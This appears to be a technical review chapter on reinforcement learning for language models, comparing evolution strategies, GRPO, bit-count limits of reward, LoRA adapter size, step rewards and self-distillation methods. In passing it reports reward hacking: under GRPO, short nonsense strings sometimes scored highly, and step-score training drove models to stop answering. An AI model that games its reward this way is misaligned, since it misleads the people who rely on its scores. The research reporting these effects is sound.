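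Better models may also be common among those with weights close to a trained model's. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model improve it on a particular task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, for 12 out of 18 models, random search found versions that did better on the GSM8K word problems. These results suggest that evolution strategies might work simply by finding good altered copies of a model and moving its weights towards theirs.

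Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, showed that this can't be the whole explanation. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, using 30 copies of the model per update. For most of training, every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. The same thing happened in a network with 60,000 weights that learned to recognise digits from a random start, so the effect does not depend on pretraining.

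An example with made-up scores shows how this is possible. Suppose the current model scores 70 points, and noise lowers its copies' scores to 60 on average, with a typical variation of 3 points. In nearly every group of 30 copies, all of them will score below 70, but some noise patterns will do less harm than others. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the noise patterns have almost the same length, so the general damage from moving away from the current model is about the same for each. The remaining differences in score indicate which directions are better.

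The update is also much shorter than the noise, about 9% as long with the settings Dailey and colleagues used, because the random parts of the 30 patterns largely cancel out. The general damage grows with the square of the distance, so it falls from 10 points to less than 0.1. The useful part doesn't cancel, and in this example it could raise the score by up to 1.5 points if the variation in scores comes entirely from the slope.

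Several of their experiments support this account. With less noise, more copies beat the original, but training made less progress because the score changes irregularly over very short distances, which hides the slope. The copies' ranking under strong noise still resembled their ranking under weak noise. Using only the best of the 30 copies, with its noise shortened to the length of a normal update, improved the model less than averaging all 30. Increasing the number of copies beyond about 30 brought little further gain.

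*Hyper-ES* is therefore right about the angles, but a nearly perpendicular update can still work. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a seven-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The model can still improve because most of those irrelevant movements hardly affect its score.

### What the irrelevant movement does

Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't matter for the training task may still affect other tasks. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on their four tasks one after another and found that evolution strategies changed its weights about 90 to 100 times as much as GRPO did. Nearly all of this extra change behaved like a random walk. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge outside the training, the model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following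 instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

Longer training made the forgetting worse. With 300 updates per task, the model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks, so Hoy and colleagues used only 100 in the rest of their sequential experiments. Qiu and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about evolution strategies when they trained a model to give short answers. Evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward, and never produced the short strings of nonsense symbols that sometimes got high scores under GRPO. But Qiu and colleagues trained on only one task, and on the first task of their own series, Hoy and colleagues also saw slightly less change with evolution strategies than with GRPO. The difference appeared when they measured how training on one task affected the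 others.

The random movement can eventually harm the training task too. Liang and colleagues found that the reward often rises, peaks and then declines if the settings stay the same. In their explanation, the model soon makes most of the available progress in the steep directions, while small losses from drifting in the many nearly flat directions keep adding up. Larger populations and early stopping both reduce the drift. GRPO showed a similar but less regular decline, so noisy gradient estimates can cause this problem even when a backward pass computes the updates.

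## How many bits a verdict carries, and whether that matters

Every method so far needs more attempts when the feedback is a reward than when it is a target, partly because a verdict carries less information, which can be measured in bits. But the number of bits only sets an upper limit on what a network can learn from its feedback, and researchers disagree about how much this limit matters for language models.

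### Surprisal and entropy

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Less likely events carry more information. The information carried by an event of probability p, called its surprisal, is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and zero for a certainty.

Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and the network has no reason to prefer any of them, so its guess is right 1% of the time. A teacher who gives the right answer supplies log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. A good verdict supplies 6.64 bits too, since it identifies the same answer. But 99% of verdicts are bad, and a bad verdict supplies only −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits. The average verdict therefore supplies 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.08 bits, about one eightieth of what the teacher gives.

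This average is the binary entropy of the verdict. For a success rate of p, the formula is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from a good verdict | Bits from a bad verdict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit on average, and far less when the network rarely succeeds. A language model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would get an average of 0.00018 bits from a verdict on its choice, compared with 16.6 bits from being told the correct token. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of being right at least once. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested a task of this kind, memorising one random value, in a small experiment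 with 60 training runs. The results agreed with the prediction that learning from right-or-wrong feedback takes far more attempts than learning from the correct answer.

It is less clear how much of training happens at such low success rates. If every tenfold rise in the success rate took the same amount of computation, a model that started at 1 in 100,000 would spend four fifths of its training below 10%. But scaling laws usually describe the loss or the error rate, not the success rate. If every tenfold fall in the error rate took the same amount of computation instead, much of the training would happen at high success rates, where verdicts again carry few bits, but so do targets.

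### Why a verdict cannot carry more than the right answer

Anyone who has both the network's guess and the right answer can work out the verdict, so the verdict adds no information to the right answer.

Some popular comparisons wrongly conclude that the verdict is more informative than the target when the success rate p is above 50%. They compare −log₂ p, the information the target supplies when the network's favourite answer is right, with H(p), the verdict's average over both outcomes. At a success rate of 90%, these are 0.15 and 0.47 bits. But the target supplies more than 0.15 bits in the other 10% of cases, and with only two possible answers its average is also 0.47 bits.

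When there are more than two possible answers, the target carries more information than a verdict. Suppose the network gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these are accurate. The target then supplies 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits on average, and a verdict on the first answer supplies 1 bit. The difference of 0.49 bits is the average uncertainty left after the verdict, because a bad verdict doesn't show which of the other two answers is right. A verdict on the second or third answer would supply even less, 0.88 or 0.72 bits.

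This proof works only if the target determines the verdict on every possible guess. It does when there is a single right answer, but it may not when the target is just one of several acceptable answers. In Ackley and Littman's task with 126 acceptable outputs, a learner shown one of them still doesn't know which others are acceptable, so a verdict on a different output can add information. The same is true of writing essays and computer programs, where many different answers are acceptable.

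### Ord's estimate for language models

A language model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a verdict, so the gap per token is much larger. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the shift from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

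Picking out one token from the vocabulary takes about 16 bits. A trained model can guess much of this from the context, so Ord assumes that each token of ordinary text supplies about 3 bits. He assumes that the reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt. An early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, which he rounds to 10,000. He guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or more would use a million tokens.

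| Task | Tokens per attempt | Bits per token from reward | Shortfall against 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Long software task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times |

The shortfall is smaller when training on shorter attempts. But the calculation treats all tokens as equally quick to process, and writing text token by token usually takes longer than reading existing text.

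Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he estimates has a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But 30 bits is the space each parameter takes up in a computer, and training may not be able to fill it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only about 0.2 bits per token. Using 0.2 instead of 3 would still leave 2,000-fold and 200,000-fold shortfalls.

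Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the feedback allows. A graded score can carry more than 1 bit. Much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, also has little value.

His best guess for why reward training has still worked so well is that it teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas next-token prediction teaches something about every topic people write about. As evidence, he cites DeepMind's Atari-playing system, in which learning one game usually interfered with learning another. He therefore expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as reward makes up more of their training. The bit count alone can't confirm this hypothesis about breadth.

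### Training only a few numbers

If reward supplies so few bits, a model should need little room to store what it learns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter. Training changes only the adapters. The rank is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices, so at rank 1 the adapter for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

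Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a policy gradient. Training only rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In supervised training on large datasets, small adapters matched full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

The researchers had expected this from counting bits. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million adjustable numbers. By the same reasoning, a small adapter could hold the information from the verdicts on the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on reward without supervised fine-tuning first.

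*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used far smaller adapters. The method lets the weights move only in a few fixed directions, chosen partly from the model's own weights and partly at random. Training sets only how far to move in each direction, and many layers share the same setting. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K word problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly.

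| Adjustable numbers | Trained on reward | Trained on written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

The adapter's 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 verdicts. The adapter could store only a tiny fraction of the information those verdicts could carry, yet it achieved most of the improvement, so a shortage of bits can't have been the main obstacle on this task. Most of the verdicts presumably served to average out noise.

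The rise from 76% to 91% may exaggerate what the model learned. In a second series of experiments with different settings, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on the same test before training. That series also included harder tests, and the average score over six tests was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 adjustable numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights could change.

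All of these tests use math problems, and the results depend on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen's earlier training included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have contained the knowledge it needed, so that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

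### Do more bits need a larger adapter?

These results fit the bit count, but they would also fit any other reason why reward training needs only small changes. A better test is to vary the number of bits and see whether the required adapter size changes. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and three kinds of feedback: a verdict on the final answer, a separate model's score for each reasoning step, and a score for each token that measured agreement with a larger model. The untrained model answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly.

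| Feedback | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per attempt | 55.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| One score per step, at its peak | 46.7 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| One score per token | 42.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

Rank 1 was enough for all three, within the variation between runs. The feedback with the fewest bits also produced the highest accuracy. Only the verdict depended on whether the answer was correct, and this may have mattered more than the number of bits. The score for each step favoured solutions with many steps, and the models trained on it eventually stopped giving answers.

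The experiment was small, though. Each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even the densest feedback may not have filled the smallest adapter's capacity. The test set had 100 questions, too few to detect small differences.

Larger adapters can do worse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that accuracy under GRPO was stable at low ranks and collapsed abruptly at high ones. Larger batches and more attempts per question did not fix this. A lack of storage can't be the reason, because a high-rank adapter can hold everything a low-rank one can.

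*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) offers a different explanation for the success of rank 1. At a single token, the correction to a weight matrix is the delta of each receiving unit times the output of each sending unit, which is a rank-1 matrix. But back-propagation from a target gives corrections of the same form, and the sum of many such corrections generally has a higher rank, so this argument doesn't explain why reward and targets should differ.

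### Whether the few bits are the useful ones

A common reply to Ord's estimate is that reward's few bits are all about the goal, while most of the bits in a text are about wording and other details that don't affect success. For example, suppose a model begins its solutions with "First" or "So", each with probability 0.5, and the opening has no effect on whether the answer is right. If a teacher always writes "First", every supervised example pushes the model towards "First". With reward, the two openings are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the pushes cancel on average.

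Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this explains their results. Supervised training also has to fit the irrelevant details, and 13 numbers leave little room for them. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written itself. They note that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

Irrelevant details cancel because the model wrote the attempts itself, so its choices match its own probabilities on average. The formula for the loss doesn't cause this, since with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the policy-gradient update for a successful attempt has the same formula as the update for a teacher's text. Consistent with this, Xiong and colleagues found that training only on rewarded attempts was competitive with GRPO.

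Experiments have shown that reward can produce large improvements in mathematics with much smaller updates than written solutions need. The explanation in terms of relevant and irrelevant bits is still an argument, not a measured result. It also doesn't apply to a model that never succeeds, because verdicts that are always bad carry no bits.

### Rare successes and large gradients

Another reply is that a rare success carries much more than 1 bit. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, that success carries about 20 bits. This is correct, but such successes are so rare that they add only 0.00002 bits per attempt to the average. The 1-bit limit applies to that average, so a single verdict can exceed it. Experiments would have to show how much of the 20 bits one update retains, but with a small learning rate it is probably little.

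Thinking Machines Lab shows that a policy-gradient update can't carry more information about the rule that determines the reward than the advantage does, even though the gradient has billions of components. The gradient of the attempt's log-probability doesn't depend on that rule, and the verdict affects the update only through the advantage, a single number that multiplies every component. With a verdict and a fixed baseline, the update therefore carries at most 1 bit about the rule. The proof covers only policy gradients, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a method that also learns to predict what happens during an attempt could get more information from the attempt.

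Still, a few bits can change a model's behaviour a lot. If a model already has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem, about 10 bits are enough to pick the best one, and this choice may then affect every answer it gives. The gradient's billions of components mostly show which weights make this kind of attempt more likely, which is information the model already contained. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reward training selects among things the model can already do. To test how simple the change is, it trained small adapters to imitate a reward-trained model on just 100 problems, and it describes the change as low-dimensional.

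The proof also doesn't limit how much of its own output a model can memorise. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that the 1-bit limit applies to answers the model doesn't produce, while training can still store the answers it produces often. It measured this on addition problems by comparing how well an adapter predicted the answers it had trained on with how well it predicted new ones, then subtracting what adapters trained on other additions achieved. At the same accuracy, supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples and GRPO about 57, so targets left only about three times as much in the weights.

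### One verdict for many steps

Theorists have also compared the two kinds of feedback by counting attempts instead of bits. They ask how many more attempts a learner needs if it gets one score at the end instead of a reward after every step.

If the final score is the sum of the step rewards, the difference between learning from final scores and learning from separate step rewards can be small. Suppose attempts combine three kinds of steps, A, B and C, whose separate rewards are unknown. An attempt with A and B scores 1, one with B and C scores 1, and one with A and C scores 2. The only solution is that A and C are worth 1 each and B is worth 0, so a learner can work out the step rewards from the totals.

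*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this idea. The learner works from a fixed set of recorded attempts. It finds the step rewards that best fit the totals, then uses them as if someone had supplied them. The number of extra attempts it needs grows only as a power of the number of steps, provided that the records contain enough examples of each relevant step, though not necessarily whole attempts that resemble a good one. The paper concludes that any advantage of step-by-step feedback in practice probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms.

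*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out exactly how the number of attempts needed grows with the number of steps, H, when the score is the sum of the step rewards. It grows as H⁴ if the learner sees only the total score and as H³ if it sees each step's reward, so a 20-step task needs about 20 times as many attempts with only the total. Comparing pairs of attempts, as in RLHF, leads to the same dependence on H.

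The result is less favourable if the learner has to collect its own attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that a single score is still almost as good when a limited range of experience covers everything the learner might do. But a learner that first fits the step rewards and then uses them to guide exploration can get stuck, because an early mistake may keep it away from the attempts that would correct it. They also constructed two-step tasks, with rewards that depend on d features, where the number of attempts needed grows as d² with step rewards but exponentially with a single score.

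*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies verifiers, which are models that learn to judge chains of reasoning. It derives that labelling each step in a chain of n steps reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n. This factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, and the paper reports measuring the 6.7-fold reduction. The result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, whose proof allows for gaps of this size.

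However, a verdict on a long calculation is usually not a sum, because one wrong step typically ruins the answer. Ren and Xie proved that when a result is good only if every step is right, the number of recorded attempts a learner needs can double with every additional step. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 attempts to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate below one eighth. This is because, as with the ten binary digits judged by a single verdict, an attempt with one mistake gets the same verdict as one with twenty.

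How serious this is depends on how good the model already is at each step. If it has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it completes about one attempt in a million, and the average verdict carries 0.00002 bits. If the chance is 95%, it completes 36% of its attempts, and the average verdict carries 0.94 bits. Ren and Xie's exponential bound applies to a fixed set of recorded attempts, whereas a language model can make new attempts as it improves.

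## Getting more than a verdict from the environment

A computer program that fails a test usually produces more information than the result itself, such as an error message, the number of the line that caused the error and the input that triggered it. Training only on whether the program passed discards this information. Several methods try to keep it and turn it into something close to a target for each token. They need very different amounts of extra feedback, which can be a score for each reasoning step, a stronger model's assessment of every token or a written comment.

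### A score for each step

A process reward model is a learned predictor that scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. If a derivation goes wrong at the seventh step, the score can drop there without lowering the scores of the first six. People can supply the scores it learns from, but this is expensive. Shan and colleagues mention a cheaper method, estimating a step's value by sampling. If a model completes a solution eight times from the same step and six completions reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This method requires extra computation to generate the completions.

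Earlier studies found that scoring each step improved mathematical reasoning more than giving one score per problem. But it matters how a trainer adds up the scores. In Gernitis's experiment, models trained on step scores eventually stopped giving answers. The program counted every line as a step, and the scoring model judged only whether a step looked promising. Each token's advantage was the sum of the adjusted scores of all the steps still to come. If every step scores 0.2 above average, the first token has an advantage of 2 in a 10-step solution and 10 in a 50-step solution, even though the longer solution's reasoning is no better.

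Accuracy fell to zero between the 60th and 80th updates, regardless of adapter size. By then the solutions were reaching the length limit. The oversized advantages appeared earlier, around the 28th update on average, and acted like a learning rate about nine times too high.

### A stronger model's opinion of every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher can write solutions whose tokens serve as targets, but like recordings of an expert driver, these cover only situations a good teacher gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens.

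The example is again the sentence "the cat sat on the", with made-up probabilities for the teacher. The signal for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Signal | Delta from reverse KL | Delta from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.25 | +0.36 | +0.5 |
| sofa | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.19 | −0.3 |
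| moon | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.17 | −0.2 |

A policy gradient can use the signal of the chosen token as its advantage. If the student picks "sofa", the advantage is −0.92. The signal averages −0.54 over the student's own choices. The negative of this average, 0.54, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models are and is zero only when they agree. If the teacher's probabilities for all three tokens are available, a trainer can follow the gradient of this measure exactly, which gives the deltas in the fifth column. The last column uses the teacher's probabilities as ordinary targets, so each delta is target minus output. In both cases, every output unit gets its own error at every token, even though nobody has written a correct solution.

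Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares its method to having a chess coach grade each of a player's own moves, from "blunder" to "brilliant". In one example, a four-billion-parameter student model was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. A much larger teacher model gave the strongest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of thought. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

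On-policy distillation can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who started with a model that solved 55.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In the lab's own replication, an eight-billion-parameter model went from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, though it extrapolated a trend to get this figure.

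A stronger teacher doesn't always help, however. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained, as one would expect. It fell back to the same level when they used a seven-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Distillation trains the student to choose tokens as the teacher does, and the larger teacher's choices were nearly the same as those of the small, weaker one.

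Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to offer something the student hasn't already learned, and that the two must start out reasoning in similar enough ways. Training the student on some teacher-written solutions first can make their reasoning more similar. They also found that the teacher's signal becomes less reliable later in an attempt, which is a problem for tasks that need very long attempts.

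### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation has no obvious use for the most capable models, since nobody has a stronger one to teach them. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the stronger teacher with the student itself, after it has received feedback. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), appeared in January 2026. On a programming task, one round goes as follows:

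1. The model writes several programs for the same problem.
2. The environment runs them on test cases. A failure produces a message such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input.
3. The training software builds a second prompt from the problem and the feedback. If another attempt at the problem succeeded, it can include that attempt as a sample solution.
4. The same model processes its original attempt again after this longer prompt and computes a new probability for every token. It doesn't write anything new.
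5. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback. The second set counts as fixed, so the model can't close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

In one of their examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer contains `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct for the task as stated, but the feedback is "Don't include n." The made-up probabilities below show what might happen just after the second "n".

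| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| + 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 |
| ) | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 |

The feedback hardly changes the probabilities of earlier tokens, such as the function's name, so those tokens receive a signal close to zero. GRPO would instead give every token of a failed attempt the same negative advantage. The feedback does not contain the corrected program. The correction comes from the model's existing ability to follow an instruction in its prompt, and training makes the corrected behaviour more likely when the instruction is absent.

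### What SDPO achieved

Hübotter and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Some of the tests provided feedback during training, and the full set determined the final score. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

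Part of the gain came from the feedback and part from having a separate signal for each token. With the signals averaged over each attempt, so that all its tokens shared one number, the method still beat GRPO but did worse than the full version. In shorter runs comparing kinds of feedback, error messages alone led to 39.9%, successful attempts alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. Adding the original attempt to the combined feedback lowered the result to 44.5%, because it tied the self-teacher too closely to what the model had already written.

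The method also works without messages, as long as some attempts succeed and can serve as feedback for the others. On science questions and a tool-use task, two models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. The difference varied a lot between subjects. In chemistry, one model reached 80.0% with SDPO, compared with at most 57.5% with GRPO, but in biology both models did better with GRPO.

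One test used nine programming problems, each so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from error messages before the first success. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in one long conversation. For most of the hard problems in this series, the initial self-teacher never wrote a working program itself, but it could still mark down the tokens that led to an error.

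Other groups have found that SDPO has a smaller advantage over GRPO. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues used the same model and division of tests and got 47.3% for SDPO, close to the original result, but 45.6% for GRPO. Model size also matters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older series, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because small models are worse at using feedback in a prompt.

### A right answer does not certify the reasoning

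When SDPO uses a successful attempt as feedback, it relies on the steps in that attempt, but the verdict covers only the final answer. Shan and colleagues point out that the steps may include detours, or mistakes that happened to do no harm. Two successful attempts may also take incompatible routes, giving the student conflicting targets, so that it learns a compromise that follows neither.

They tested the idea by adding five different distillation losses to GRPO, with the model's own correct attempts as feedback. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO alone averaged 39.6%, and the five combinations ranged from 34.4% to 39.1%. Their own method, in which the correct attempt affects only the size of each update, reached 43.2%. But SDPO scored 41.5% when restricted to the same feedback. Learning from a model's own correct attempts can therefore beat GRPO, and some of the poor results may come from how the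 distillation loss interacts with GRPO's loss.

### Information the student will not have

The self-teacher's advantage comes from information that the student won't have after training. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text, and gave the self-teacher reference solutions. The trained model began to mention a "reference solution" that was nowhere in its prompt. In one answer it wrote that its calculation must be wrong because it supposedly didn't match the reference solution. Such leaks became more frequent throughout the 100 updates, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then declined.

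The student can't match a teacher whose choices depend on information the student can't see. Suppose a question has two equally plausible reference solutions, and the self-teacher gives probability 1 to 9 as the next number after reading one, and to 12 after reading the other. The student's best option is to give each number a probability of 0.5, which leaves a gap of 1 bit that no legitimate learning can close. Each update still pushes the student towards whichever solution is in the self-teacher's prompt. These pushes cancel on average, but the student can also reduce its loss by memorising which solution belongs to which question. The gap between student and teacher shrank steadily with a separate teacher that saw only what the student saw, but soon stopped shrinking with the self-teacher.

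Yang and colleagues tried using only the self-teacher's most likely token as the target, and this made the leaks worse. Their remedy is to let the reward set the direction of every update and the self-teacher only its size. In a successful attempt, the weight of a token is

weight = probability with the extra information / probability without it

After a failed attempt, the fraction is inverted. If the extra information raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the weight is 1.1 after a success and about 0.91 after a failure, so the token gets more of the credit or less of the blame. The weight is always positive, so it can't reverse the direction of the update. The method also limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2.

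On five benchmarks that combine images and text, the model averaged 51.5% before training, 52.5% with ordinary self-distillation, 52.7% with SDPO, 53.9% with GRPO and 56.2% with the new method. The gain over GRPO is surprisingly large given that, with the published settings, the self-teacher changes a token's update by at most 10% and its influence falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 updates.

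Extra information can also do harm without leaking. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems, with and without full solutions in the prompt. Without a solution, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182 expressions of doubt such as "wait", "maybe" or "check". With one, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such expressions. A model often needs to consider alternatives to catch its mistakes, but it has little reason to when the solution is in its prompt.

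They then trained the model on 800 correct answers that were either all hesitant or all confident. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems was 54.8% before this training, 51.0% after training on the hesitant answers and 20.2% after training on the confident ones. Both sets of answers were correct, so correctness alone doesn't make a target suitable for a particular learner. SDPO with full solutions as feedback lowered the AIME score by about 40%, and shorter solutions lowered it less.

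Hübotter and colleagues had seen the same shortening as a benefit. On one chemistry question, SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens, while GRPO used 5,549, repeated itself and got the answer wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that both findings can be true. Confident shortcuts work well when the training covers a narrow range of similar questions, but a habit of checking is more useful on unfamiliar problems, which leave more room for error.

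### Matching the feedback to the attempt

Even a good solution can be poor feedback if it has little in common with the student's attempt. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three ways of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 mathematics problems. The first, GRPO, used verdicts. The second gave the self-teacher a reference solution. In the third, a 32-billion-parameter critic copied the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones.

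| Feedback | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict (GRPO) | 19.7 | 76.7 |
| Reference solution | 30.6 | 86.7 |
| Corrected version of the student's attempt | 35.8 | 90.0 |

A reference solution may name its variables differently or do things in another order. The self-teacher then gives lower probabilities to the student's tokens almost everywhere, even in an entirely correct attempt, so differences in style make the real correction hard to detect. With the corrected version, the signals were positive up to the mistake and sharply negative just after it. A critic that wrote "This step is correct" without copying the step produced the same diffuse penalties as a reference solution. Kara and Ersoy suspect that copying works because language models readily continue text already in their prompt.

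The test set had only 30 problems, and each figure is the method's best result at any point in training, so the exact differences are uncertain. The approach also depends on attempts worth correcting. When an attempt was hopeless from the start, the critic wrote a completely new solution, and the signals looked like those from a reference solution.

### Training the teacher too

SDPO does not train the model to make better use of feedback. The self-teacher does improve, because it shares its weights with the student, and in the programming experiment the student eventually surpassed the self-teacher's initial accuracy. But Li, Nijkamp and colleagues found that the self-teacher's signals quickly became worse at separating right attempts from wrong ones during training. As the student learns the easy corrections, adding the feedback makes less difference.

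The paper's method, variational policy distillation, therefore trains both the teacher and the student. Teacher updates use the verdicts to train the model, with feedback in its prompt, to give higher probabilities to successful attempts and lower ones to failures. Student updates are ordinary self-distillation. One teacher update for every five student updates worked best. More frequent teacher updates changed the student's targets too fast, and less frequent ones left the targets out of date.

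| Test, with the eight-billion-parameter model | GRPO | SDPO | Both roles trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 45.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| Science, with successful attempts as feedback | 73.1 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Science, with the model's own critique as feedback | – | 74.9 | 78.1 |

The last row is useful for questions on which every attempt fails, since the model can criticise a failure without a success to compare it with. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) proposes a different way to improve the teacher, which is to make a trial update to the model on the whole batch of attempts and then use the updated model as the teacher. Lessons from the other attempts then affect how it judges each one.

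### A better teacher can still lower the reward

Moving a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse, depending on how a method measures the distance between them. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They describe a case with three possible answers. The table adds numbers to that case and shows one small, idealised step, whose size depends on how much the probabilities change.

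| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after reverse KL step | Student after cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.255 | 0.225 |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.410 | 0.435 |

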